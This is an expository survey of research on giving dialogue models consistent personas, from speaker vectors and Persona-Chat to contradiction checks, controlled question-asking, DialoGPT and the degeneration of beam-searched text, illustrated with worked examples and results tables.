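Li and colleagues wanted the model to have a persona, which they defined as the character that an artificial agent "plays or performs" in conversation. A persona combines elements of identity, such as background facts, with a way of using language and a style of interaction. They added that a persona is adaptive, since the same character may show different sides to different people.

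### One vector for each speaker

Their first design, the Speaker Model, gives every user in the training data a speaker embedding, or speaker vector. The encoder reads the message as before. The change is in the decoder, whose LSTM gates normally depend on the previous hidden state and the current token. In the Speaker Model they also depend on the vector of the person who is supposed to be replying:

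gate = σ(A × previous hidden state + B × current token + C × speaker vector)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A, B and C are tables of learned weights shared by all speakers. The candidate value for the cell comes from the same three inputs, with tanh in place of σ. Only the speaker vector differs between users, and it stays the same for the whole reply. The decoder receives this vector at every token, so its influence, unlike that of the message summary, doesn't have to last through a long chain of updates.

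The paper's example is a user called Rob, whose vector lies near those of people who often mention England. The decoder has written "in" and must choose the next token. It gives each token a score, raises e to that score, and divides by the total to get a probability. With made-up scores of 1 for "England" and 2 for "the US", and no other candidates, the probabilities are 27% and 73%. If Rob's vector shifts the scores to 2.5 and 1.5, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Without the vector, the decoder would always choose the country that more users mention.

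The training data had no label marking Rob as English, because labelling tens of thousands of users by age, gender or home would have cost far too much. Instead, each user's vector starts as small random numbers, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. When the decoder gives a low probability to a token that Rob wrote, the program corrects both the shared weights and Rob's vector. After many corrections, the vector captures whatever helps predict Rob's replies, which may be dialect, favourite subjects or a habit of answering in one word.

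Users who reply in similar ways end up with similar vectors, which lets the model answer questions that a user was never asked. For example, two users may both sound British, but only one was asked "Where do you live?" during the months of recording and answered "in the UK". Because their vectors are close together, training on that reply also raises the probability of "in the UK" for the other user. This is an informed guess, and it would probably be wrong for a British-sounding user who had moved to Spain.

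### Adapting to the listener

People also adjust to whoever they are talking to. In the television comedy *Friends*, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. The second design, the Speaker-Addressee Model, replaces the single speaker vector with one computed from both people:

V = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the vector of the person replying, vⱼ is the vector of the person who sent the message, and W₁ and W₂ are two more tables of learned weights. Because the tables differ, swapping the two people changes the result. For example, if each character's vector were a single made-up number (0.5 for Ross, 0.2 for Monica and 0.9 for Rachel), with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, Ross replying to Monica would give tanh(0.3), or about 0.29. Monica replying to Ross would give −0.29, and Ross replying to Rachel would give −0.38. The decoder receives V at each token,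 just as it received the speaker vector.

If the two people never spoke to each other in the training data, the model can still draw on any conversations between others with similar vectors.

Both designs still tended towards generic replies, so Li and colleagues kept MMI reranking. The program ranked candidates of at most 20 tokens by:

log p(R | M, v) + λ log p(M | R) + γ|R|

M is the message, R the reply, v the speaker vector, and |R| the reply's length, while λ and γ are weights. Only the first term includes v. The reverse network used for the second term had no speaker information, so that term rewards a reply for fitting the message even if it doesn't fit the speaker.

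### Results on Twitter and television scripts

The Twitter data covered the first half of 2012 and 74,003 users, each with at least 60 conversational turns. It contained about 24.7 million exchanges, each made up of a message, the turn before it and the reply. Training took about a month on one graphics card. The dataset had identifiers only for the people replying, so Li and colleagues used television dialogue for the Speaker-Addressee Model. They first trained an ordinary model on some 60 to 70 million film subtitles, then adapted it to 69,565 turns by 13 characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

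| Test | Ordinary model | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92 | 1.12 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU with MMI | 1.41 | 1.66 | – |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Television, BLEU with MMI | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

On Twitter, adding speaker vectors cut perplexity by 10.6% and, without MMI, raised BLEU by 21.7%. With MMI, the paper reports a BLEU gain of 11.7%, but the rise from 1.41 to 1.66 is 17.7%. The error matters a little because Li and colleagues argue that speaker vectors help less once MMI has made the replies more specific. The corrected gain is much closer to the gain without MMI, and in BLEU points it is larger (0.25 against 0.20). MMI alone raised BLEU by more than speaker vectors alone.

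These BLEU scores are very low partly because each test message had only one reference reply, a deliberate choice to avoid mixing in other people's personas. On an older Twitter test set with up to ten references per message, the ordinary model with MMI scored 5.82 and real human replies scored 6.08. The human replies were scored against one fewer reference, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the narrow gap supports Ritter and colleagues' doubts about BLEU.

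Sample replies show the differences between speakers more plainly. For ten randomly chosen users, the Speaker Model's answers to "Where is your hometown?" included Manchester, Liverpool, Texas and LA, as well as the uninformative "My hometown." For three of the ten, the model said it had eaten "spag bol" for dinner. The researchers noted that British users seemed to be over-represented in the data.

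The Speaker-Addressee Model did no better than the simpler one on the scripts, which Li and colleagues attributed to the small amount of data. It did learn to use the addressee's name. When Emily, a character from *Friends*, asks "Do you love me?", Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* replies "Of course, I love you, Emily." The two never share a scene, so the model can't have copied the line from a conversation between them. But the reply is out of character for Sheldon, and nearly every pairing in the printed examples produced a similar declaration.

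### How consistent the speakers were

Strangers can't judge whether a reply is true of an ordinary Twitter user, so the human evaluation measured only whether two answers were consistent with each other. Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions, such as "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?", and had the Speaker Model answer each pair as 20 random users. Five judges compared each of the 480 pairs of answers with a pair from the ordinary model with MMI, and said which system was more consistent and whether the difference was clear or slight.

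Excluding ties, the judges found the Speaker Model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, though most of those preferences were slight. The Speaker Model was clearly better in 6.1% of cases and the ordinary model in 1.6%. *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Jiwei Li's dissertation, scores the comparison differently, giving a model one point for each judge who clearly preferred it and half a point for each weaker preference. On that scale, the Speaker Model averaged 1.33 out of 5 and the ordinary model 0.99.

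This is partly because the ordinary model was hard to beat. Its answers reflect the consensus of some 70,000 people, which is safe for many questions. For example, "I'm not pregnant" is a plausible answer for most users, whatever else they say about themselves.

Two users' answers, which the paper prints in full, show where the method worked and where it failed:

| Question | First user | Second user |
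|---|---|---|
| Where is your hometown? | I'm from England. | I live in Indonesia. |
| Where are you from? | I'm from England. | England, you? |
| In which city do you live now? | I live in London. | I live in Jakarta. |
| In which country do you live now? | I live in England. | I live in Indonesia. |
| What is your major? | Business. You? | Business, you? |
| What did you study in college? | I did business studies. | Psychology, you? |
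| How old are you? | I'm 18. | I'm 18. |
| What is your age? | I'm 18. | I'm 16. |

The second user's vector was strong enough to produce Jakarta and Indonesia, which were unlikely consensus answers among mostly British and American users. But when asked "Where are you from?", the second user replied "England, you?", exactly as the ordinary model had. For that wording, the model's general tendency outweighed the vector. The first user's answers are weaker evidence of the vector's effect than the column suggests, because England was a common answer anyway.

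Li and colleagues described the model as a trade-off between a personal model and a general one, and called their gains "not spectacular". A speaker vector makes some answers more probable, but it contains no list of facts and no record of what the model has already said, so nothing checks a new answer against earlier ones.

### Learning from a person's other writing

A new character also needed recorded replies, but few conversations are available for roles such as a nurse or a travel agent. Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, turned to non-conversational text. Blogs, diaries and emails show a good deal about how someone writes, and most people on Twitter post far more often than they reply.

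Such posts have no message to respond to, so a sequence-to-sequence model can't use them directly. Luan and colleagues trained two networks with separate encoders and a shared decoder. One learned to answer messages by training on about 4 million exchanges among 7,000 Twitter users. The other was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the text it is given, and it trained on single posts by a chosen user. Training alternated between a batch of conversations and a batch of posts, so the decoder learned to answer people in general while picking up the chosen user's vocabulary and tone.

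They tried this on 20 prolific users in two versions. In one, they trained a separate model for each user. In the other, they used a single model with speaker vectors, starting the new users' vectors at random and learning them only from those users' posts.

| | Ordinary model with MMI | Separate model per user | One model with speaker vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.17 | 39.83 | 43.21 |
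| BLEU | 1.31 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Judges' score against the ordinary model | – | 0.504 to 0.491 | 0.514 to 0.486 |

For the last row, seven judges saw five of the real user's tweets and chose which of two replies that user seemed more likely to have written. The version with speaker vectors won by a very small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.026). Luan and colleagues suspected that five random tweets were often too few to show a person's style.

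The improvement in perplexity also varied between users. It was large for a technical support worker and for someone who constantly used exclamation marks, but slight for people who mostly chatted about their day. When a customer reported that a login page kept returning them to the start, the ordinary model replied "Ah, ok. Thanks for the info." The support worker's version replied "I'm sorry to hear that. Have you tried clearing your cache and cookies?" The method seems to have learned a job better than a personality. It also needed a lot of text, as each of the 20 users had written at least 9,000 posts.

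### Reading and reusing a speaker vector

An engineer couldn't change a character's home from London to Leeds by editing its vector. The numbers have no labels, and the character's home, age and manner are spread across them. Recommendation systems, which represent customers with similar vectors, still have this problem. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as effective for ranking products but hard to interpret, whereas anyone can inspect a written profile. Dialogue researchers moved to written profiles in 2018.

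Speaker vectors are still used, and they now need much less text. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) learn a vector of 128 numbers for each person from 8 to 64 posts. A small network converts the vector into a prefix, which is added before the prompt of an already trained language model. The language model itself doesn't change. A second network estimates a new person's vector in one step, and about 30 seconds of further training on that person's posts improves the estimate.

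The language model can easily learn to ignore the speaker vector and make the same predictions for everyone. Cho and Cheong therefore penalize the model during training unless it predicts a person's posts better with that person's vector than with a stranger's. An earlier system by Al-Rfou and colleagues, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes, had a related problem. The conversation often revealed so much about its author that little was left for the speaker vector to capture, so they also trained the model to predict replies from the author alone.

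To test the new vectors, Cho and Cheong had the language model answer interview questions as people it had not seen in training. A separate program, trained on real posts, then used the answers to guess each person's type on the Myers-Briggs scales, a popular personality scheme with four either-or categories. Given one person from each side of a category, it ranked them correctly 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best rival method reached 66%, and vectors from the wrong people gave 47%. On two other collections, with labels for the better-supported Big Five traits, the signal was weak for every method. Simple statistical tests could also recover the Myers-Briggs categories from the vectors with 64% to 74% success, so the vectors are no longer completely unreadable, though a broad trait such as introversion is much less specific than a home town.

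### Imitating a particular person

Li and colleagues ended their paper with the much larger ambition of taking the profile of any individual, unknown in advance, and generating conversations that "accurately emulate that individual's persona". They wrote that this did "not seem too far-fetched" with enough data from enough different speakers.

How well a model can pass for a particular person depends on who is reading. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared a volunteer's real replies with ones that language models had written from years of the volunteer's private messages. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Both groups were tiny, but the difference is unsurprising, because strangers can only judge whether a reply sounds human. Most people who come across a social media account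 are in the same position.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested how well a system could imitate the lead author in live chat. For each reply, the system searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat. It supplied them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, together with his autobiography, his personality test scores and a description of his writing style. Friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and tried to identify him. They chose him over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend took his place and impersonated him, they picked the system over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the language model was already old. In an earlier round of tests with only humans, participants identified their friend in 17 of 30 attempts, which also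 doesn't show that they could do better than chance.

Newer models don't reliably imitate a stranger's style from a sample of their writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared product reviews that six models wrote in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers with the reviewers' originals. Most of the models fell short. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied many of its phrases and whole sentences from the reviews it was supposed to imitate.

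## Personas written as text, 2018 to 2020

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the speaker vectors of Jiwei Li and colleagues with written profiles of about five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Once a network has learned to use such profiles, anyone can give it a new character by writing one, without collecting conversations by that character. Changing a detail, such as the character's home from London to Leeds, only requires editing the text. The persona prompts of today's chat models use the same idea.

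### How crowdworkers built Persona-Chat

Conversations from Twitter and film subtitles came without profiles, so Zhang and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk to write both profiles and conversations for a dataset called Persona-Chat. The first group of workers invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five sentences of at most 15 words.

A second group of workers rewrote every profile in different words. People who play a character tend to repeat its wording, and a model could then find the right reply by matching words without learning what they mean. The new sentence only had to suit the same person, so "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but if a worker wrote "My dad was employed by Ford", the website asked them to try again because the sentence reused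 "Ford".

Finally, pairs of workers received one original profile each and chatted for at least six to eight turns to get to know each other. The software rejected messages that copied the profile. Workers in an early trial talked about themselves too much, so Zhang and colleagues told workers to both ask and answer questions. They collected 162,064 messages in 10,907 conversations. In one, a parent of four jokes that a childless partner gets to keep all the popcorn. The partner, whose profile mentions liking Cheetos, answers "And Cheetos at the moment!"

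### Finding the relevant line of a profile

Most of a profile is irrelevant to any one message, so the models used attention to find the lines that mattered. The simplest of these models represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers, q, and each profile sentence as another list, pᵢ. It measures how similar q is to each sentence, converts the similarities into weights sᵢ that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sentences to q:

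q⁺ = q + s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Suppose the message is "Do you have any pets?" and the profile consists of "I have a dog", "I work in a bank" and "I like swimming". With made-up similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the weights are 54%, 24% and 22%, so the sentence about the dog contributes most to q⁺. A ranking model then picks the stored human reply most similar to q⁺. A generative model writes its own reply and recomputes the weights at every token.

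In the main automatic test, each model had to pick the real reply out of 20, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The ranking model's success rate rose from 31.8% without a profile to 50.9% with one. With the rewritten profile it was 35.4%, which means much of the gain came from shared words. For the generative model, attention to the profile cut perplexity from 38.1 to 34.5. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model with the profile placed before the conversation had a perplexity of 40.5, worse than with no profile.

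Workers then chatted with the models, thinking they were talking to another worker. They rated each partner from 1 to 5 and guessed which of two profiles it had used.

| Conversation partner | Engagingness | Consistency | Profile recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| Ranking model, no profile | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Ranking model, with profile | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Generative model, no profile | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
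| Generative model, with profile | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Language model trained on Twitter | 1.75 | 1.95 | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that profiles made the models more consistent but not more engaging. The evidence for greater consistency is weak, because each model had only 100 conversations and individual ratings varied so widely that the gains of 0.08 and 0.16 could easily be chance. The ranking model's loss of 0.38 in engagingness is harder to dismiss as chance. The profiles clearly made the characters recognisable, and models trained on Persona-Chat were much more engaging to talk to than those trained on Twitter, with or without a profile.

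### Profiles from Reddit comments

A thousand invented characters cover a small part of what people are like. Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018), in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, used an archive of 1.7 billion Reddit comments to build profiles from what users had written about themselves. Their program split each user's comments into sentences and kept those that met four rules:

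- The sentence has between 4 and 20 words or punctuation marks.
- It contains "I" or "my".
- It contains a verb.
- It contains a noun, pronoun or adjective.

The rules were loose enough to accept "I am feeling happy today", although it describes a mood, and users sometimes contradicted themselves. But the rules were easy to apply and yielded more than 5 million personas and 700 million exchanges. Each training example consisted of a comment, the reply to it, and up to 100 sentences by the person who replied. The program took these sentences only from the training data, so the profile could not contain the answer to a test question.

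The best model picked the real reply out of 100 candidates 69.1% of the time without personas and 74.4% with them. Personas made of random sentences from the same user's comments gave 73.8%, nearly as good as sentences chosen by the rules, while random sentences from anyone gave 66.9%. The gain therefore came from information about the user, but little of it depended on picking out statements users made about themselves. Favourite subjects and turns of phrase may have helped as much as biographical facts.

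When the profile was "I was born in London" and the question was "Where do you come from?", the model found the reply "I'm from London, studying in Scotland." Given "I am a doctor", it answered a question about work with "I am a sleep and respiratory therapist." Both replies fit their profiles but add facts that the profiles don't contain, which a later reply could contradict.

Training on Reddit first also improved results on Persona-Chat. With the rewritten profiles, a model trained only on Persona-Chat picked the right reply out of 20 in 42.1% of cases, and one trained only on Reddit did so in 25.6%. A model trained on Reddit and then on Persona-Chat reached 60.7%.

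### The ConvAI2 competition

Persona-Chat became the task for ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition with 23 entrants. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers first ranked the systems by automatic scores and then had crowdworkers chat with the leading ones. The company Hugging Face led on every automatic score, but a team called Lost in Conversation won the crowdworker round and the main prize.

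Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, explain how the Hugging Face system worked. It was a transformer, a network that uses attention in place of a recurrent network's hidden state, so that each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. The network had already learned to predict text from more than 7,000 unpublished books, and the team then trained it further on Persona-Chat. Profile, conversation and reply all went into it as one sequence. In a shortened, made-up example, the profile is "I ski" and "I paint", the partner asks "Any hobbies?", and the reply is "I love skiing":

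| Word | i | ski | i | paint | any | hobbies | ? | i | love | skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | profile | profile | profile | profile | partner | partner | partner | self | self | self |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

For each token, the network adds together embeddings for the word, its source and its position. The source embedding lets the network distinguish a fact about its own character, such as "I ski", from something the partner said. Position numbering restarts with each profile sentence because the order of the facts doesn't matter.

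Training combined two tasks, predicting the next token and telling the real reply from a few random ones. To reply, the system generated several candidates, blocked those that copied the profile or earlier messages, and used its training on both tasks to rank the rest by their probability and by how well they seemed to fit. Giving more weight to fit kept replies closer to the profile but made them less varied.

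| | Perplexity | Real reply picked out of 20 | F1 | Enjoyment, 1 to 4 | Profile recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 | 98% |
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.8 | 3.11 | 90% |
| A person | – | – | – | 3.48 | 96% |

F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the real one, proved to be a poor guide to the quality of replies. The organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, which would have beaten all the entrants.

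The other two scores are better, but they are based on single replies to a conversation between two people, so they don't measure habits that become tiresome over several turns. When Dinan and colleagues reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which system had produced each one, a common complaint was that Hugging Face's system asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a word such as "what" or "how", compared with 12 for humans. The organisers offered this only as a tentative explanation because they had not tested the same system with fewer questions.

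They also noticed models repeating profile sentences almost word for word. This may explain why a system could be less enjoyable to talk to than a person even when its profile was easier to recognise. Even the best systems contradicted their earlier statements. One wrote "i work as a snowboard instructor" and later "i work for a food company".

### Checking replies for contradictions

A model with "I have a dog" in its profile can still write "I have never owned a pet". That reply is fluent and on topic, so it looks much like a good answer. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) added a separate check based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

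To create training data for a classifier for this task, workers reduced each profile sentence in Persona-Chat to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog), and a program then attached the triples to matching messages. Two sentences with the same triple counted as implying each other. The program created contradictions by changing part of a triple, such as by swapping "have" for "not have", "short" for "tall", or three sisters for four. This produced about 310,000 training pairs.

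Someone can own both a dog and a cat, so the program didn't treat that change of object as a contradiction. It also treated "I have a sibling" and "I do not have a sister" as compatible. But it always treated two different professions as a contradiction, although some people have two.

The case of the dog is harder than most of the training pairs. Swapping "have" for "not have" sets "I have a dog" against "I do not have a dog", but to reject "I have never owned a pet" the classifier must also have learned that a dog is a pet. If it has, it can lower the reply's score:

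new score = old score − λ × (best score − kth score) × confidence in the contradiction

Suppose the reply "I have never owned a pet" has the best score, 0.90, "My dog keeps me busy" has 0.80, and the tenth candidate has 0.50. With λ at 1, k at 10 and a contradiction confidence of 0.95, the penalty on the first reply is the 0.40 gap between the first and tenth scores times 0.95, or 0.38. Its score drops to 0.52, so the model picks the reply about the dog.

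Welleck and colleagues tested this on candidate lists in which 10 of 31 replies contradicted the profile. For facts about what the character has, the ranking model's first choice contradicted the profile in 32.5% of cases before the check and 9.0% after it. The lists contained unusually many contradictions, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary conversation. When people chatted with the model and marked its contradictions, the adjusted share fell from 25% to 16%. The check compares a reply with one profile sentence at a time, so it misses conflicts that appear only when several facts are combined. The tested version also didn't compare replies with the model's own earlier messages.

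### Training a model not to contradict itself

Like MMI reranking, the check can only choose among finished candidates. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, used the same sentence pairs to change the generative model itself. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reply a person wrote. Their method, unlikelihood training, also lowers the probability of replies known to be bad. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the two penalties are:

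for a token in a good reply: −log p

for a token in a contradictory reply: −log(1 − p)

If the profile includes "I have a dog" and the model gives "never" a probability of 0.5 after "I have", the second penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls to 0.05 when the probability is 0.05, so training pushes the probability down. The penalty applies to every token in "I have never owned a pet", including the harmless "I have", so ordinary training on good replies has to keep those words probable.

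Before this treatment, the model predicted contradictions more easily than many acceptable sentences. Contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral sentences, probably because a contradiction repeats most of the words of the statement it denies. After "I do not like running though", the model assigned "I love running" a slightly higher probability than "I despise running".

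Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while perplexity on normal conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The model rated a neutral sentence as more likely than a contradictory one in 78% of pairs, up from 18%. With a whole conversation as input, the improvement was smaller, from 37% to 70%. Margaret Li and colleagues also penalised copying. In a separate test, the share of word sequences that the model copied from the profile or the earlier conversation fell from 11.3% to 3.5%.

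Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, found that three leading models, including TransferTransfo, still chose contradictory replies far more often than the real one. The comparison is a little unfair, because each list held ten contradictions and only one real reply. The probabilities of individual words are better evidence. Given a profile that included "I am a blonde girl with short hair", one model chose the reply "What color is your hair? Mine is brown." It had assigned "brown" a much higher probability than "blonde", as a language model with no profile might.

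Their method needs no labelled contradictions. At each token, the program calculates how well a listener could tell the right profile from other profiles, and favours tokens that make this easier. Suppose that after "My hair is", the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.30 and "blonde" 0.20, while under another profile the figures would be 0.30 and 0.05. If the listener starts out thinking the two profiles are equally likely, the probability of the right profile stays at 50% after "brown" but rises to 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% after "blonde". Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives 0.15 for "brown" and 0.16 for "blonde", so the program chooses "blonde". The method reduced contradictions in all three models.

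Other researchers used inference classifiers to reward consistent replies during training, as in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019). Later research uses much of the same data. *MoCoRP* (2025), for example, builds on Persona-Chat and Dialogue NLI.

### Too much about oneself

Rewarding a model for revealing its profile may also train it to talk about little else. *COSPLAY* (2022) calls such models "egocentric" and gives examples in which they ignored the user's feelings and replied with facts about themselves, such as "I love to sing songs". *Partner Matters!* (2021) points out that most earlier studies had used only the speaker's own profile. The training conversations also contribute to the problem, since the crowdworkers had needed a reminder to ask questions. In a small follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues also found that a human partner's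 profile was easier to guess from the messages of a model without a profile than from those of a model with one. They suspected that the model without a profile focused more on the partner's interests.

The obvious correction is to ask more questions, though the Hugging Face system had apparently asked too many. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested this balance directly, using 28 versions of one sequence-to-sequence model that differed in their conversational behavior. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns.

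One of the two methods of control was conditional training, which adds a setting to the model's input. To control how often the model asked questions, the researchers sorted the training replies into 11 groups, in which the share of replies containing a question mark ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and gave each group its own embedding. With the 70% embedding, the model asked questions in about 66% of its replies, and the model still determined which replies contained them.

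Weighted decoding leaves the model alone and adds a bonus or penalty to certain words as it writes:

score of a word = log probability + weight × feature

To discourage repetition, the feature is 1 if the word would complete a word pair the model has already used, and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −3.5, a word that repeats a pair drops from a log probability of −1.0 to a score of −4.5, below a non-repeating word at −2.5. The method can control any feature a program can compute for a single word, but high weights ruin the text. When the researchers rewarded rare words, the reply to someone studying law changed from "That sounds like a lot of fun!" to "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

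Repetition was by far the worst fault. In the original model, 47% of word pairs had appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% in human conversation. Fixing the repetition raised the engagingness score from 2.29 to 2.82 out of 4. Also adjusting the number of questions raised it to 2.99, close to the human score of 3.04. On unadjusted scores, the model then matched the ConvAI2 winner, which had trained on about 12 times as much text.

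| Replies containing a question | Engagingness | Listening | Profile recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 86% |
| 17% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 85% |
| 49% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 84% |
| 66% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 80% |
| 80% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 79% |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 72% |

The most engaging version asked questions in 66% of its messages, more than twice the rate for people, which was 29%. The differences between neighbouring rows are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, so 66% is a rough guide at best. The version that asked 49% of the time was rated the best listener, and asking more questions did not make a model seem more attentive. It did leave the model less room to express its own character, as the last column shows. Even when almost every reply contained a question, only 11.9% of the workers complained that there were too many, but they had been instructed to get to know each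 other. See and colleagues warned that people might be less patient in ordinary social life.

An earlier project, *Aiming to Know You Better* (2018), tested which questions would reveal a conversation partner's personality. It tried sentences from Persona-Chat on a simulated partner whose whole personality was one of 100 possible facts. "How come you were rejected?" and "Maybe she just needs a friend?" were among the worst, since they make sense only in the conversations they came from.

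See and colleagues also asked the workers to rate whether they had been talking to a bot or a person, from 1 ("definitely a bot") to 4 ("definitely a human"). Real people scored 3.35, while the version of the bot that had nearly matched them in engagingness scored 2.35.

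## Large pre-trained dialogue models and sampling, 2019 to 2021

The two leading teams in the ConvAI2 competition both used transformers pre-trained on general text and then trained on the competition's conversations. Over the next two years, Microsoft, Google and Facebook built larger dialogue models, trained mostly on Reddit and other social media. They also had to decide how to turn a model's probabilities into a reply. Searching for the most probable reply had produced "I don't know" in 2015, and it made even large models produce repetitive text.

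### From LSTMs to pre-trained transformers

An LSTM processes text in order, so information about the first token of a 100-token conversation has to survive about 100 updates to reach the end. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrence and relies on attention. For each token, the transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It weights the other tokens by how closely their keys match the token's query and adds up their values in those proportions, much as the Persona-Chat models did with profile sentences. In "My dog was ill, so I took him to the vet", the query for "him" might match the key for "dog" best, so the updated numbers for "him" would carry information about the dog. The network runs several such comparisons in parallel and repeats the process over many layers.

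Any token can therefore draw on any earlier one in a single step. Training is also faster because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each prediction. An LSTM must process them one at a time. On English–German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, and needed less than a third of the computation. Long texts require much more computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, from 10,000 for 100 tokens to 40,000 for 200.

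Faster training made it practical to use far more text. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text from a large general collection. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. The Hugging Face system for ConvAI2 was pre-trained on about 800 million words of books, and fine-tuning it on Persona-Chat took ten hours on four graphics cards. Wolf and colleagues report a perplexity of 17.5 on the public validation data, about half the 35.1 of the organisers' sequence-to-sequence model. The two networks also differed in design, so pre-training may not account for the whole improvement.

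### DialoGPT

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, applied this approach to Reddit. The Microsoft team started from GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and trained it further on 147 million exchanges from 2005 to 2017, containing 1.8 billion words. DialoGPT treats a conversation as one long text and writes the continuation, without a separate encoder. The team built versions with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

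Pre-training mattered less with this much conversation to learn from. The 345-million-parameter model scored 4.6 BLEU whether it started from GPT-2 or from random weights. The smallest model gained more from starting with GPT-2, which raised its distinct-2 score, a measure of variety, from 15.9% to 39.9%.

To reduce dull replies, Zhang and colleagues first removed very bland ones, about 1% of the total, from DialoGPT's training data. They then used maximum mutual information (MMI) reranking, in which DialoGPT generated 16 candidate replies by sampling and the program picked the one from which a reverse network could best predict the user's message. They also tried training the model directly to maximise this score, but it learned to repeat the user's message, because a copy makes the original very easy to predict.

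For 2,000 Reddit messages, three judges compared pairs of replies and chose the one more likely to have come from a person. The remaining judgements in each row were neutral.

| First system | Second system | Preferred first | Preferred second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | Microsoft's earlier sequence-to-sequence bot | 76% | 20% |
| DialoGPT | DialoGPT with beam search | 54% | 40% |
| DialoGPT | DialoGPT with MMI | 41% | 54% |
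| DialoGPT | A real reply | 45% | 50% |
| DialoGPT with MMI | A real reply | 50% | 46% |

The last row doesn't show that DialoGPT conversed better than people, because the judges compared single replies, and many of the real ones were eccentric or relied on memes the judges didn't know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human. The version with beam search had the highest BLEU score, higher than the real replies, but the judges preferred the version without beam search.

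Microsoft released DialoGPT without its decoder, the program that turns the model's probabilities into replies, because the output was occasionally toxic. Anyone who wanted to use the model had to write their own decoder.

### Why probable text is unlike human text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that very probable text is usually a poor imitation of human writing. They gave GPT-2 the openings of 5,000 web pages and had it continue each for up to 200 tokens. Beam search often got stuck repeating itself, as when it kept writing the name of a Mexican university in a story about English-speaking unicorns. With a beam width of 16, 28.9% of the texts ended in a loop, compared with 73.7% for greedy decoding and 0.3% for human texts.

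Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of finished texts and found that beam search produced text with a perplexity of 1.5, while human text had a perplexity of 12.4. This ruled out the explanation that beam search had missed better texts with even higher probabilities. People regularly use words to which the model assigns a low probability, so a better search for the most probable text would produce text even less like human writing.

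Loops also reinforce themselves, because each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. The researchers suggested that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, and a very predictable word tells the reader little.

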